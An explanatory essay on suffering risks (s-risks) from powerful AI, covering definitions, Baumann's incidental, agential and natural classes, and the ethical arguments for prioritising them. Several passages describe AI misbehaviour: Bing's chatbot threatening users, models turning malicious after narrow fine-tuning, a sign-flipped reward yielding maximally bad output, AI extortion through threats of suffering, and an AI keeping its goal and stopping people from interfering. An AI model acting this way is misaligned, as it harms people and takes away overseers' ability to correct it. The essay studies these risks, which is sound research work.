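# S-risk conducive properties in powerful AI, and why s-risk researchers target them

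## What a risk of astronomical suffering is

An s-risk conducive property (SRCP) is a property that would make a powerful AI system more likely to contribute to suffering on an astronomical scale. Taylor coined the term in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a 2024 research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Identifying an SRCP requires knowing what an s-risk is, and the meaning of that term is both more exact and more disputed than "a very bad future".

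### The definition and its rivals

The "s" in "s-risk" stands for suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The definition comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, current text from August 2019), a CLR essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. What counts as an s-risk under this definition depends almost entirely on the meaning of "significant".

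Althaus and Gloor use "significant" to mean significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the sum of the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. They count only what they call action-relevant suffering, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. The universe may contain a great deal of suffering in places that nobody from Earth can ever reach, since, as Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) notes, the expansion of the universe sets a physical limit on how far anyone can get. If that suffering were counted, it might be so large that no catastrophe people could cause or prevent would be significant by comparison.

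As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that only two events could cause large-scale suffering. Event A has a 10% chance of happening and would add 100 units of suffering; event B has a 0.1% chance and would add 10,000. Expected future suffering is then 10 + 10 = 20 units. A would cause five times that amount, so it counts as an s-risk. Now suppose new evidence raises the chance of B to 10%. Expected suffering rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 units. A would cause only about a tenth of that, so it is no longer clear that A qualifies. It is odd that A's status can change when nothing about A has changed, but the definition ensures that any event that qualifies would, if it happened, cause a large amount of suffering relative to the total expected.

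The definition needs a charitable reading when an event is nearly certain. If A were the only danger, with a 99% chance of causing 100 units of suffering, expected suffering would already be 99 units, and A happening would raise it by only one. The sensible comparison is between the world with A and the world without it, which differ by 100 units.

An older wording with a simpler threshold still appears in Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017). The FAQ opens with the Althaus and Gloor definition but later describes s-risks as events that would bring about astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel used much the same threshold in a 2017 talk at a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), and added conditions on the kind of suffering. In the transcript, *Why S-risks are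 the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, he speaks of "severe involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale". The written version, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), keeps "severe" and drops "involuntary".

These definitions differ in how they treat mild pain. If a settled galaxy held enough contented people who occasionally got a toothache, the toothaches could add up to more than all the suffering in Earth's history. That would count as a realised s-risk under the older wording, but not under Daniel's, which requires the suffering to be severe. Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, the answer depends on what else could happen in the future. If much worse outcomes have a real chance of happening, the toothaches are trivial by comparison. But their definition has no severity condition, so it doesn't settle the old ethical dispute about whether enough mild pains can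 add up to the equivalent of a terrible one.

The word "involuntary" matters less, and DiGiovanni treats it as inessential. A civilisation of willing ascetics might count as an s-risk under a definition that includes all suffering, but not under one limited to involuntary suffering. The guide concentrates on involuntary suffering because fewer people dispute that all of it is bad, and because the arguments for working on s-risks hold whether or not voluntary suffering is included.

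CLR has since put the relative definition at the top of the written version of Daniel's talk, and DiGiovanni's guide also starts from it, so it is the definition to keep in mind.

### Why factory farming does not qualify

People who write about s-risks often mention factory farming, mostly as a model of how an s-risk could come about. By DiGiovanni's figures, meat production killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020, and the rise of the industry plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all suffering on Earth to date. Daniel assesses factory farming on two scales borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, scope (the number of individuals affected) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). A fatal car crash, for example, has high severity but tiny scope. Daniel judges the life of a hen in a battery cage to be so bad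 that it would be better not to bring her into existence, which puts factory farming about level with an s-risk in severity.

Animal agriculture falls short in scope. Baumann says in a footnote that it is not an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand or more).

That judgment is based on absolute size. The relative definition usually gives the same answer, since even a modest chance of something far larger raises expected future suffering well above anything on Earth today. But if someone gives space settlement and digital minds no chance at all, they expect only familiar kinds of suffering, and a few more centuries of factory farming would be a significant share of it. Presumably the word "cosmically" is meant to keep this from counting as an s-risk, although Althaus and Gloor explain only "significant".

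The absolute threshold also has a problem. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a mostly approving review of Baumann's later book on s-risks, objects to defining them by total suffering on an unprecedented scale. Measuring against the past is somewhat arbitrary. If Earth's history had been a thousand times more painful, some future catastrophe would no longer count as an s-risk, even though it would be just as terrible for those in it.

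### S-risk and existential risk

Existential risk, or x-risk, is better known than s-risk. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups together two very different kinds of disaster, a future with nobody in it and a future full of misery, because both count as failures of potential.

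The clearest example of an existential catastrophe that is not an s-risk is extinction without suffering. If everyone on Earth died painlessly in their sleep tonight and no sentient being ever existed again, that would fit any reading of Bostrom's definition but none of the definitions of s-risk above. Extinction can also come with suffering, for instance if the AI system that killed everyone then ran simulations containing minds that suffer.

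Althaus and Gloor describe an s-risk that is not an x-risk. In their example, a future already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event then creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy are only about one in ten billion of the population, but they are more than a quadrillion times as numerous as all the people now alive. Althaus and Gloor don't consider this an x-risk because humanity has still achieved something close to the best future it could hope for. They acknowledge that potential has been lost in one weak sense, since the 10²⁵ could have been happy too.

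Baumann sets out the possible combinations in a grid. The grid includes "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger computer program that can themselves suffer.

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **X-risk** | Uncontrolled AI | An empty universe |
| **Not an x-risk** | Suffering subroutines that are useful to a thriving civilisation | A utopian future |

The lower left cell is the controversial one. Baumann points out that it is empty if "potential" means the potential for a future free of severe suffering, because then every s-risk is an x-risk by definition. Daniel's talk introduced s-risks as a subclass of x-risks, and *Risks of astronomical suffering*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, does the same based on Bostrom's original definition. In 2019 CLR qualified this claim in the written version of Daniel's talk, using the example of a universe that is a quarter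 suffering and three quarters happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this universe as humanity's full potential, and would then have to accept that an s-risk can occur without being an x-risk.

How much of the s-risk category lies inside the x-risk category depends on what one thinks a good future is, and people will continue to disagree about that. It also depends on how one defines existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that notion less than clear and asks, among other things, whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value.

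A measure can reduce s-risk without doing much to reduce extinction risk, and vice versa. Daniel's written talk gives the toy example of a guarantee that a superintelligent AI will shut itself down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, because a thousand years is ample time to kill everyone, but it would rule out suffering that lasts for millions of years. Disaster shelters may help humanity survive, but to a first approximation they don't improve the quality of the future that follows. Whether preventing extinction or preventing s-risks deserves more effort is a moral question as well as a factual one.

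### What has to be true of the future

For s-risks to be a practical concern, suffering on that scale has to be possible in the future. The literature relies on three assumptions to argue that it is.

One reason suffering could reach an astronomical scale is the number of beings who may exist. DiGiovanni considers it plausible that the long-term future will contain far more sentient beings than today's human and animal populations. Baumann observes that the absolute amount of suffering could rise even if the share of lives that go badly falls.

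The second assumption is that people or machines will settle space, since numbers of that order require room. Althaus and Gloor argue that almost any powerful system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to do this, because it brings control over more resources, and that even a small portion of those resources would be enough for an enormous amount of suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, agrees that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space. But it calls Torres's forecast of conflict there largely flawed and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

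The third assumption, that digital minds can suffer, is the most contested. It greatly affects estimates of how much suffering is possible, because computer programs are easy to copy and do not need a habitable planet. DiGiovanni calls the position philosophically controversial and says only that some theories of consciousness allow it. Daniel goes further, saying that most current positions in the philosophy of mind allow for sentient machines, at least in principle. He points to whole brain emulation as one route, in which a computer simulates a particular human brain in enough detail to do everything that brain does. Researchers have drawn up a roadmap for that technology, though nobody knows whether it will work.

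Baumann adds a well-known thought experiment in which the neurons in a living brain are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If the person is still sentient at the end, silicon can support sentience. If not, the person should have lost sentience at some point along the way, and it is hard to say where.

Thought experiments of this kind support little more than possibility in principle. They do not show that the claim is likely to be true of software that someone actually runs in trillions of copies. Baumann answers that certainty is unnecessary and that being unable to rule the possibility out is enough for moral concern. This is a fair reason for precaution, but it does not help estimate how likely an s-risk is.

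Not all s-risks depend on digital minds. Settlers could bring wild animals to many planets, along with the hunger, disease and predation those animals suffer, and Baumann also mentions a malevolent totalitarian dictator. Still, in a written talk, Daniel names artificial sentience and superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) as the most plausible enabling technologies, and most of the scenarios with vast numbers of suffering beings require artificial sentience.

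In these scenarios, some AI programs might therefore be victims, and others might cause the suffering. A system can cause suffering without feeling anything itself. Research on SRCPs is about AI as the cause.

### Where the idea comes from

Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it, even if human values guided the process. Since many people care deeply about humanity's spread into the cosmos, he recommended that those worried about suffering bargain for stronger safeguards rather than try to stop it. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". The Foundational Research Institute, for which Daniel spoke in 2017, made the subject its main focus and later became CLR. Baumann publishes with a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, and his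 FAQ names these two as the only groups with an explicit focus on s-risks. They divide the work to some extent. DiGiovanni describes the Center for Reducing Suffering as working on the ethics of suffering and on political institutions, while CLR concentrates on conflict between AI systems. For 2025, CLR planned to focus mainly on building expertise and working relationships with AI safety researchers, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes (Taylor and Cook, 2025, *2025 Plans*). The literature is small, and when Baumann announced his book, he gave the lack of a comprehensive introduction to s-risks as one reason for writing it. Much of the agreement in this literature is among colleagues who share a moral outlook, so it should not be treated as independent confirmation.

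### The vocabulary of AI safety

A language model is a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues. Familiar chatbots are language models. Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They run huge quantities of text through it, compare its predictions with what came next, and let an algorithm adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, to make its predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen to change how it behaves.

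A system's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training, and anything unlike them is out-of-distribution. Taylor describes an experiment in which Maxime Riché fine-tunes a model to act spitefully in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. Riché then tests whether the spite also appears in quite different, out-of-distribution settings. The distinction matters for s-risks in particular because, as Taylor concedes, nobody can currently simulate a confrontation between two very powerful AI systems faithfully enough to check what they would do, so any prediction about it extrapolates from easier cases.

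A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. A model that can compose a credible threat has a capability. If it tends to make threats even when offering a compromise would have served as well, it also has a propensity. Evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. If a model writes a good threat when a tester asks for one, the result shows very little about whether the model would ever make a threat unasked.

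Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants, though it can still fail through incompetence or bad information. A misaligned system is not trying to do what its operator wants, even if it behaves like an aligned one for long stretches. DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding s-risks. It is not sufficient because an aligned system would faithfully carry out a cruel operator's wishes, and it is not necessary because a misaligned system might pursue a goal that nobody gave it without ever causing suffering on a large scale.

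## Suffering caused on purpose, as a side effect, or by nature

Baumann's typology, published in 2018 and updated in 2022, sorts s-risks by how suffering on an astronomical scale would come about, which can't be determined just from whether an AI system is aligned. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else, agential if an agent causes it intentionally, and natural if it arises without any agent's intervention. Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, since many may come from sources nobody has thought of yet.

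### The three classes

An incidental s-risk can arise without ill will. Suppose a civilisation spread across many stars needs an enormous amount of computation, and the most efficient way to get it is to run digital minds. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests to Baumann that artificial minds might also learn more efficiently from negative signals, so the most efficient minds for the work might be ones that suffer. Whether this becomes an s-risk depends on how hard it is to design such minds to suffer little or not at all, which DiGiovanni leaves open. If it is very easy, the s-risk is unlikely. If it takes extra resources, some of those in charge won't have enough reason to spend them. They may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but still refuse to use the resources, and Baumann counts both cases as incidental s-risks.

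Research could have the same effect. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of intelligent life to learn what other civilisations are like before it meets any. A crude simulation would probably contain nobody who could suffer, but it wouldn't predict much. A detailed one might contain many generations of sentient organisms that starve and eat each other, and sparing them would make the forecast less accurate.

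Human history has precedents for agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. A dictator who believes that rule-breakers deserve to suffer could use advanced AI to make his rule permanent, then punish people far out of proportion to what they did, for as long as he liked. DiGiovanni gives a reason to think that cruel people are over-represented among those who seek power. Sadism correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a bent for manipulating others), so people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at getting into positions where they can. In an escalating conflict, one side may also threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can in order to make the other yield, and then carry out the threat. The wider literature on existential risk uses "agential risk" differently, to mean the danger from agents willing to destroy the world, as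 in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*.

The standard example of a natural s-risk is wild-animal suffering on many planets. Baumann worries less about this class, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because the Milky Way may hold billions of planets that could sustain life, and the absence of visible civilisations does not show that those planets have no animals. If such suffering already exists, the risk is that people who could one day relieve it never do. Relieving it would also mean settling space, which would give the settlers the means to cause suffering on purpose or as a side effect.

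The same animals on the same planets would count as an incidental s-risk if settlers had brought them there while making the planets habitable. Because the typology classifies s-risks by cause, two identical populations of victims can fall into different classes. No AI system causes a natural s-risk, so SRCPs are relevant only to the other two classes.

### Indifference and intent

Early work on superintelligent AI focused mostly on accidents that leave the future without value. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe these as cases where an AI kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or leaves some form of humanity alive in a future that people today would consider worthless. They argue that the future could also have negative value, and that even an indifferent AI could cause this. Althaus and Gloor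 imagine an indifferent AI that builds worker robots, factories and supercomputers across the galaxy and accepts suffering minds among them for even the slightest benefit to its goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is mainly about a different danger, a powerful AI creating suffering on purpose. CLR used to focus on conflict, but now also considers AI systems with a motive to create suffering outside any conflict. "Motive" here means what a system's choices steer towards.

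An indifferent AI does not need a concept of suffering, because it plans around what it is trying to produce, and whether the machinery suffers makes no difference to those plans. An AI that aims at suffering has to be able to recognise it, which makes such an AI rarer. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky points out that most simple goals lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. A fate worse than death requires an AI that picks out one small, terrible region of possible outcomes.

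Greater AI power also affects incidental and deliberate suffering differently. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an indifferent AI ran that many and one in a billion suffered, there would be 10¹⁶ suffering minds around each star, over a million times the number of people now alive. But the AI doesn't aim to raise that fraction. If it finds a more efficient process that happens to be painless, it will switch to it, so better technology could reduce the suffering. An AI that values suffering for its own sake would use every gain in resources and skill to produce more. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik expects suffering to be far less dense when it is incidental than when an AI optimises for it.

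It should also be easier to stop an indifferent AI from causing suffering than one that wants the suffering itself. For the indifferent AI, a painless method that uses no more resources would be enough, and so would a mild aversion to suffering among its goals. A painless method would not satisfy an AI that wants suffering, so someone would have to remove the motive, keep the AI from gaining power, or offer it something it wants more. An AI that uses suffering as a threat is an intermediate case, because it has reason to stop once its opponent gives in.

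These differences affect which safety work is useful. DiGiovanni lists alignment research as one way to prevent incidental s-risks, since an uncontrolled AI might run huge numbers of computations that suffer in order to make and carry out its plans. Alignment would not remove the risk entirely, because an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without doing much about the suffering in it. Deliberate harm gives researchers a second aim, which still makes sense if alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it would rather misaligned AI systems were indifferent to people than actively malicious. DiGiovanni suggests that coarsely steering an AI's preferences might achieve something like this without fully solving alignment. This idea concerns systems that do not exist yet and still needs testing.

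### A malicious AI that nobody meant to build

Harm by an AI is deliberate if the AI intends it, even if its developers did not. Training may produce a malicious AI by accident.

DiGiovanni describes several ways this could happen without the developer intending it. A training process might favour AI systems that harm others, much as evolution seems to have favoured malevolent traits in some humans. An AI might also pick up vengefulness from the human writing it learns from. DiGiovanni's example is Bing's chatbot, which was briefly prone to threatening its users in 2023. CLR's agenda adds that language models sometimes turn malicious after fine-tuning on data as harmless as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

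Much of the confusion comes from the word "accident", which has two senses. In the first, the developer did not intend the result, so a sadistic AI and an indifferent AI can both be accidents. In the second, the suffering was a by-product of what the AI was trying to do, which is true only of the indifferent AI. Suffering can also be an accident in the second sense but not the first. For example, a company might knowingly deploy an AI that runs suffering digital workers because they are profitable.

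### When suffering is a means

Is the harm deliberate if an AI threatens to create suffering, would much prefer not to, and carries out the threat when its opponent refuses to yield? By then, creating the suffering gains the AI nothing in the current dispute, though it may want future opponents to believe its threats.

A rough way to tell deliberate suffering from incidental suffering is to ask whether the plan would still work without it. Digital workers who felt nothing would still get the work done, so their suffering is incidental. A threat to create minds would not frighten a compassionate opponent if those minds felt nothing. The threat depends on their suffering, so that suffering counts as deliberate even though the AI takes no satisfaction in causing it.

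An extorter would accept the same gains without the suffering, which is merely instrumental to getting the concession it wants, whereas a sadist would refuse because it wants the suffering itself. Researchers do not always use the word "instrumental" consistently. Althaus and Gloor use it for the by-products of an indifferent AI and call extortion "strategic", while Baumann describes suffering in scientific experiments as instrumental but classifies it as an incidental s-risk.

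Some experiments are hard to classify. A researcher who tests a drug on simulated animals would be glad if they felt nothing, but one who studies pain needs them to feel it. By the test above, the suffering in the second case is a means, whichever category Baumann puts it in. Entertainment raises the same problem. Baumann lists violent games with sentient characters under incidental s-risks, which fits a player who only wants a realistic fight but not one who would be disappointed to learn that the victims felt nothing.

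### Near misses and the flipped sign

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most mistakes in giving an AI its goals would leave it indifferent to suffering. If developers almost succeed in giving it good values, suffering will affect its decisions, and an error can lead it to increase suffering instead of reducing it. Writers on s-risks call this a near miss, meaning an alignment attempt that almost succeeded, whereas in ordinary safety work the term means an accident that almost happened.

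Tomasik illustrates the idea with an AI built to maximise V, a perfect representation of human values. If an error flips the sign, the AI maximises −V instead, making the world as bad as it can by human standards. A more accurate specification of V would make the result worse. Tomasik calls this a toy example and lists some defences, such as error-correcting memory and having separate teams each write the specification. He also gives a human example from 2016, when a worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a fraudulent email was "legitimate". The reply did harm that gibberish would not have done, and the worker later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".

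A sign error of this kind once occurred in a real training run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by scoring each continuation. Training then rewarded the language model for high scores and penalized it for straying too far from ordinary text.

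Let *r* be the score of a continuation, ρ the probability that the original model gave it, and β the strength of the penalty. Ideal training would make the model produce each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore rewarded low scores while still keeping the model close to natural language, and ideal training would now make the probabilities proportional to ρ·e^(−r/β).

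In a hypothetical example, two continuations are equally likely under the original model, but the good one has a score of 2β and the bad one has a score of −2β. The intended training would make the good one about 55 times as likely as the bad one (e⁴ ≈ 55), and training with the flipped sign would reverse that ratio.

Ziegler and colleagues told human raters to give sexually explicit text low ratings, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it started from an innocent passage. They call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that a stop cord like the one in Toyota's factories, which any rater could pull, might have prevented it.

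The bug shows that one mistake can make a system optimise for the opposite of the good behaviour its developers specified, and that its output can stay fluent. It does not establish how often this would happen with more careful engineering, or whether a developer could miss such a mistake in a high-stakes system. The 2019 fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, and the raters' scores did not measure suffering.

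Later work suggests that a reward model's preferences can reverse without a flipped sign in the code. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before fine-tuning, the model built on Llama (a family of openly available language models) never scored the harmful answer higher in any of the eight areas of advice tested. Afterwards, it did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from the seven areas it had not trained on. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points. When the fine-tuning taught a preference for politeness instead, the model scored the harmful answer higher in about 10% of pairs.

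This is still some way short of an s-risk, because Puri and Prakash reversed the preferences on purpose and the harm was bad advice. The effect was also weaker on broad, open-ended questions, where the model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. The result is most useful as evidence that a narrow error in training data can have effects well beyond the subject of that data.

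Yudkowsky would protect early AI systems from this danger by leaving out the information that creates it. An AI that contains all of V also contains what it needs to work out the worst possible world, which an extorter could use as its most effective threat. He considers adding a decoy, a harmless event that the AI ranks as worse than anything else, so that a flipped sign would produce the decoy instead of torment. He concludes that the simple version would fail, since the AI would see that the decoy is dangerous only because it appears in its own goals, and would leave it out of its successors. He prefers an AI with limited tasks that never learns which outcomes are worse than death. If human trainers give death and everything worse the same label, "bad", the AI has no ranking of those outcomes for a flipped sign to reverse.

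Tomasik extends this worry with a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose that by default the future holds a millionth of the suffering it could hold. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if a sign error made the AI seek suffering instead, it would produce the maximum. If the chance of such an error is greater than one in a million, the concern for suffering does more harm than good on average. Tomasik doesn't endorse this as an overall conclusion, and the answer depends entirely on numbers that nobody knows. He draws a similar conclusion about alignment research. There would be almost no near misses without such research, because nobody would be aiming at human values, and none if the research were perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and it is unclear which side of the peak the world is on now.

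Not every near miss causes suffering on purpose, though. Tomasik also imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, so the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. He calls that suffering incidental, while DiGiovanni discusses a similar AI under agential s-risks and writes that it could "intentionally" maximise the number of suffering minds. Tomasik's label fits better, because the AI intends to create minds that match its faulty description and would meet its goal just as well if those minds did not suffer.

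### Knowing indifference and obedient cruelty

Harm is incidental rather than deliberate, in the sense used here, if an agent knows it is causing suffering but carries on because it doesn't care. DiGiovanni discusses slavery, where most of the suffering came from slaveholders who wanted the labour and gave no moral weight to the people who did it. He makes an exception for corporal punishment, since a whipping is meant to hurt. The same person often caused both kinds of harm. Calling the forced labour incidental does not excuse it, and only implies that the slaveholder would have used a cheaper machine if there had been one.

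The aligned AI that carries out a cruel ruler's orders is harder to classify. If he orders it to torment his enemies, this is an agential s-risk, because he intends the suffering. The AI also plans to cause suffering, but only because he ordered it to, and it would plan a flood defence just as carefully if he asked.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* instead sorts scenarios by who is responsible, distinguishing human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Government repression then falls under misuse, along with AI systems that suffer as a by-product of what people use them for, even though only the repression is intended to cause harm. This grouping is more useful to a regulator who needs to know whose conduct to control, while Baumann's classes are better for predicting what the responsible agent would do if circumstances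 changed.

A malicious ruler could use an AI to harm his enemies even if the AI had no malice of its own. To prevent any malevolent person from gaining sole control, DiGiovanni recommends that AI laboratories improve their security against hackers and set up internal checks and balances. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also lists misuse and the concentration of political or economic power among the ways AI could increase suffering. Developers could also train an AI to refuse orders to inflict such harm, but they would then have to accept that it would not always obey its operator.

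## Why deliberate harm is given priority, and the case against

CLR's present focus depends on two claims. The first is that preventing s-risks should be a top priority for people who want to improve the long-term future. The second is that, among s-risks, suffering an agent causes on purpose deserves special attention.

DiGiovanni bases the general step on three premises, which Baumann (2020) had set out in much the same form in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. The first is that people should concentrate on the long-term future, since most of the beings who matter morally may live then and present actions can predictably help them. The second is that reducing intense suffering should be among their main aims. The third is that the best way to reduce it over the long term is to prevent the worst outcomes that could plausibly happen. The argument needs all three, because someone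 who cares about the future but not especially about suffering might work on preventing extinction, and someone who doubts the focus on worst cases might try to end existing kinds of suffering.

### Why the long-term future

Longtermism, the premise about the future, makes a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that future beings count and may vastly outnumber those alive today. One objection to acting on this, which Knutsson (2025) considers in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, is that someone suffering now has an immediate claim on other people's empathy, and that it may be wrong to pass them by even if work on s-risks would prevent more suffering in the end. Knutsson, who is affiliated with the Center for Reducing Suffering, doesn't endorse the objection, but he thinks current suffering should get significant resources.

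He also looks for work that would serve both goals. Helping the victims of a war of aggression to recover and defend themselves relieves suffering now, and it might make such wars less rewarding for later aggressors. He values that deterrent effect because he regards conflict as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. But many uncertain steps separate a present-day war from a conflict on a cosmic scale, so the main reason to give this aid is that it helps people today.

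The practical half of longtermism is harder to defend, because the effects of present actions over millions of years may be unpredictable. DiGiovanni replies that we don't have to predict effects that far ahead if the world may soon enter a lasting state. AI could bring about such a state. An AI that pursues a goal will judge every plan by that goal, including plans to change it, so it will usually have reason to keep the goal and pass it on to its successors. If the AI also defeated its competitors and stopped people from interfering, its goal could shape the future for a very long time, and so could anyone who had influenced that goal at the start. Early AI systems are therefore an attractive target for work to reduce s-risks, provided somebody can tell which lasting states are prone to them. DiGiovanni concedes that this may be very hard.

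### Weighing suffering against happiness

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views on which preventing suffering, or at least intense suffering, matters much more than other aims. Some versions hold that it takes a large amount of happiness to outweigh a small amount of suffering. DiGiovanni gives the example of an action that would lead to one extra experience of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. Someone who objects to the action has a more suffering-focused ethics than someone who finds it acceptable. On stricter versions, such as negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in the worst suffering.

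A person can also prioritize s-risks without ranking suffering above happiness in general. The Asymmetry is the view that creating someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone with a happy life is at best neutral. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about making existing people happier, but they can't treat new happy people, however many there are, as compensation for new miserable ones.

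Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally and add them up. If the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering, they may think that losing it through extinction would be worse than the s-risks it brings. Althaus and Gloor express this dispute by comparing the ratio of happiness to suffering that a person expects in the future with that person's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. By that person's values, reducing extinction risk does good only if the expected ratio is higher than the exchange rate. If the expected ratio were 100 to 1, for example, survival would look good to a classical utilitarian, whose exchange rate is 1, and bad to someone whose exchange rate is 1,000.

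Some prominent effective altruists have privately put the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high, because it leaves almost no room for sources of suffering that nobody has thought of. They accept that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

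Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare what future agents will want for others with what people today would want after long reflection. The two could agree, be unrelated, or be exact opposites, in which case future agents would value precisely what people today would most want to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect exact opposition to be rare because it is only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Future agents will also have powerful technology for getting what they want, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settling space would be good on most views that judge the future by adding up welfare, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

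Their own figures show how fragile such estimates are. They roughly modelled what would happen if today's civilisation, with its humans and animals, spread into space. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the result was positive. When they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more influence, the suffering of wild animals made the result negative. They also acknowledge that agents who don't care about suffering could do devastating harm as a side effect.

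S-risks might be the better thing to work on even if the future is good overall, because priority depends on how much an extra year of effort achieves. DiGiovanni suggests that the best opportunities may still be open, since few people have looked for them. Avoiding a terrible future may also require fewer things to go right than creating a wonderful one, which requires many at once. But s-risks may be less neglected than they look, because people may solve parts of the problem for other reasons. For example, reducing political polarisation might help prevent s-risks, and many people already work on that without having s-risks in mind. DiGiovanni leaves open whether s-risks are easier to reduce than other long-term dangers, so a classical utilitarian has a reason to look into them but not yet a reason to put them first.

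### Risks taken for someone else's benefit

Knutsson argues for caution without adding up happiness and suffering. He starts with everyday risks. Rushing an injured person to hospital by car puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but it seems right if it gives the patient a good chance of avoiding chronic pain. Driving the same way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be unjustifiable. Knutsson calls such a gain a pure benefit because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

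Settling space to create happy lives is like driving dangerously for pleasure, but the possible harm is far worse. The possible victims cannot consent, and the benefit would go to others. Knutsson points out that a terrible future and a splendid one would contain different individuals. This means the victims would never have had a chance of benefiting from the risk.

This argument supports limits on what people may do in pursuit of a splendid future more strongly than it supports working on s-risks. People can impose little risk on the far future without working on s-risks, for example by treating joint pain as a doctor or by staying at home. Knutsson himself expects the main moral objection to s-risk work to be that the same effort could have gone to something more important, and rules about imposing risk don't determine what is most important.

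He also doubts that positive value exists, and sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless forever. Many people will find these views hard to accept, but his analysis doesn't depend on them, and the driving example holds equally well for someone who thinks pleasure is good.

### Keeping the choice open

Another argument for prioritizing extinction prevention is that moral views change. If humanity survives, later and perhaps wiser people can decide whether to settle space, or discover that some other aim matters more than preventing suffering. Philosophers use the term "option value" for the benefit of leaving such decisions open.

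DiGiovanni replies that survival keeps the choice open only if the survivors can still make it, and that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values no longer determine what happens. Settlers might leave for distant stars before they have thought carefully about ethics, and would then be too far apart to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from people.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who favour work against extinction, also think that option value is fairly small. They argue that people good enough to call off space settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space decently anyway, and that most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would not call it off. In one model, they gave the value of the future a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option was worth only 0.07.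 Their agreement carries some weight because option value is a popular argument for their own conclusion.

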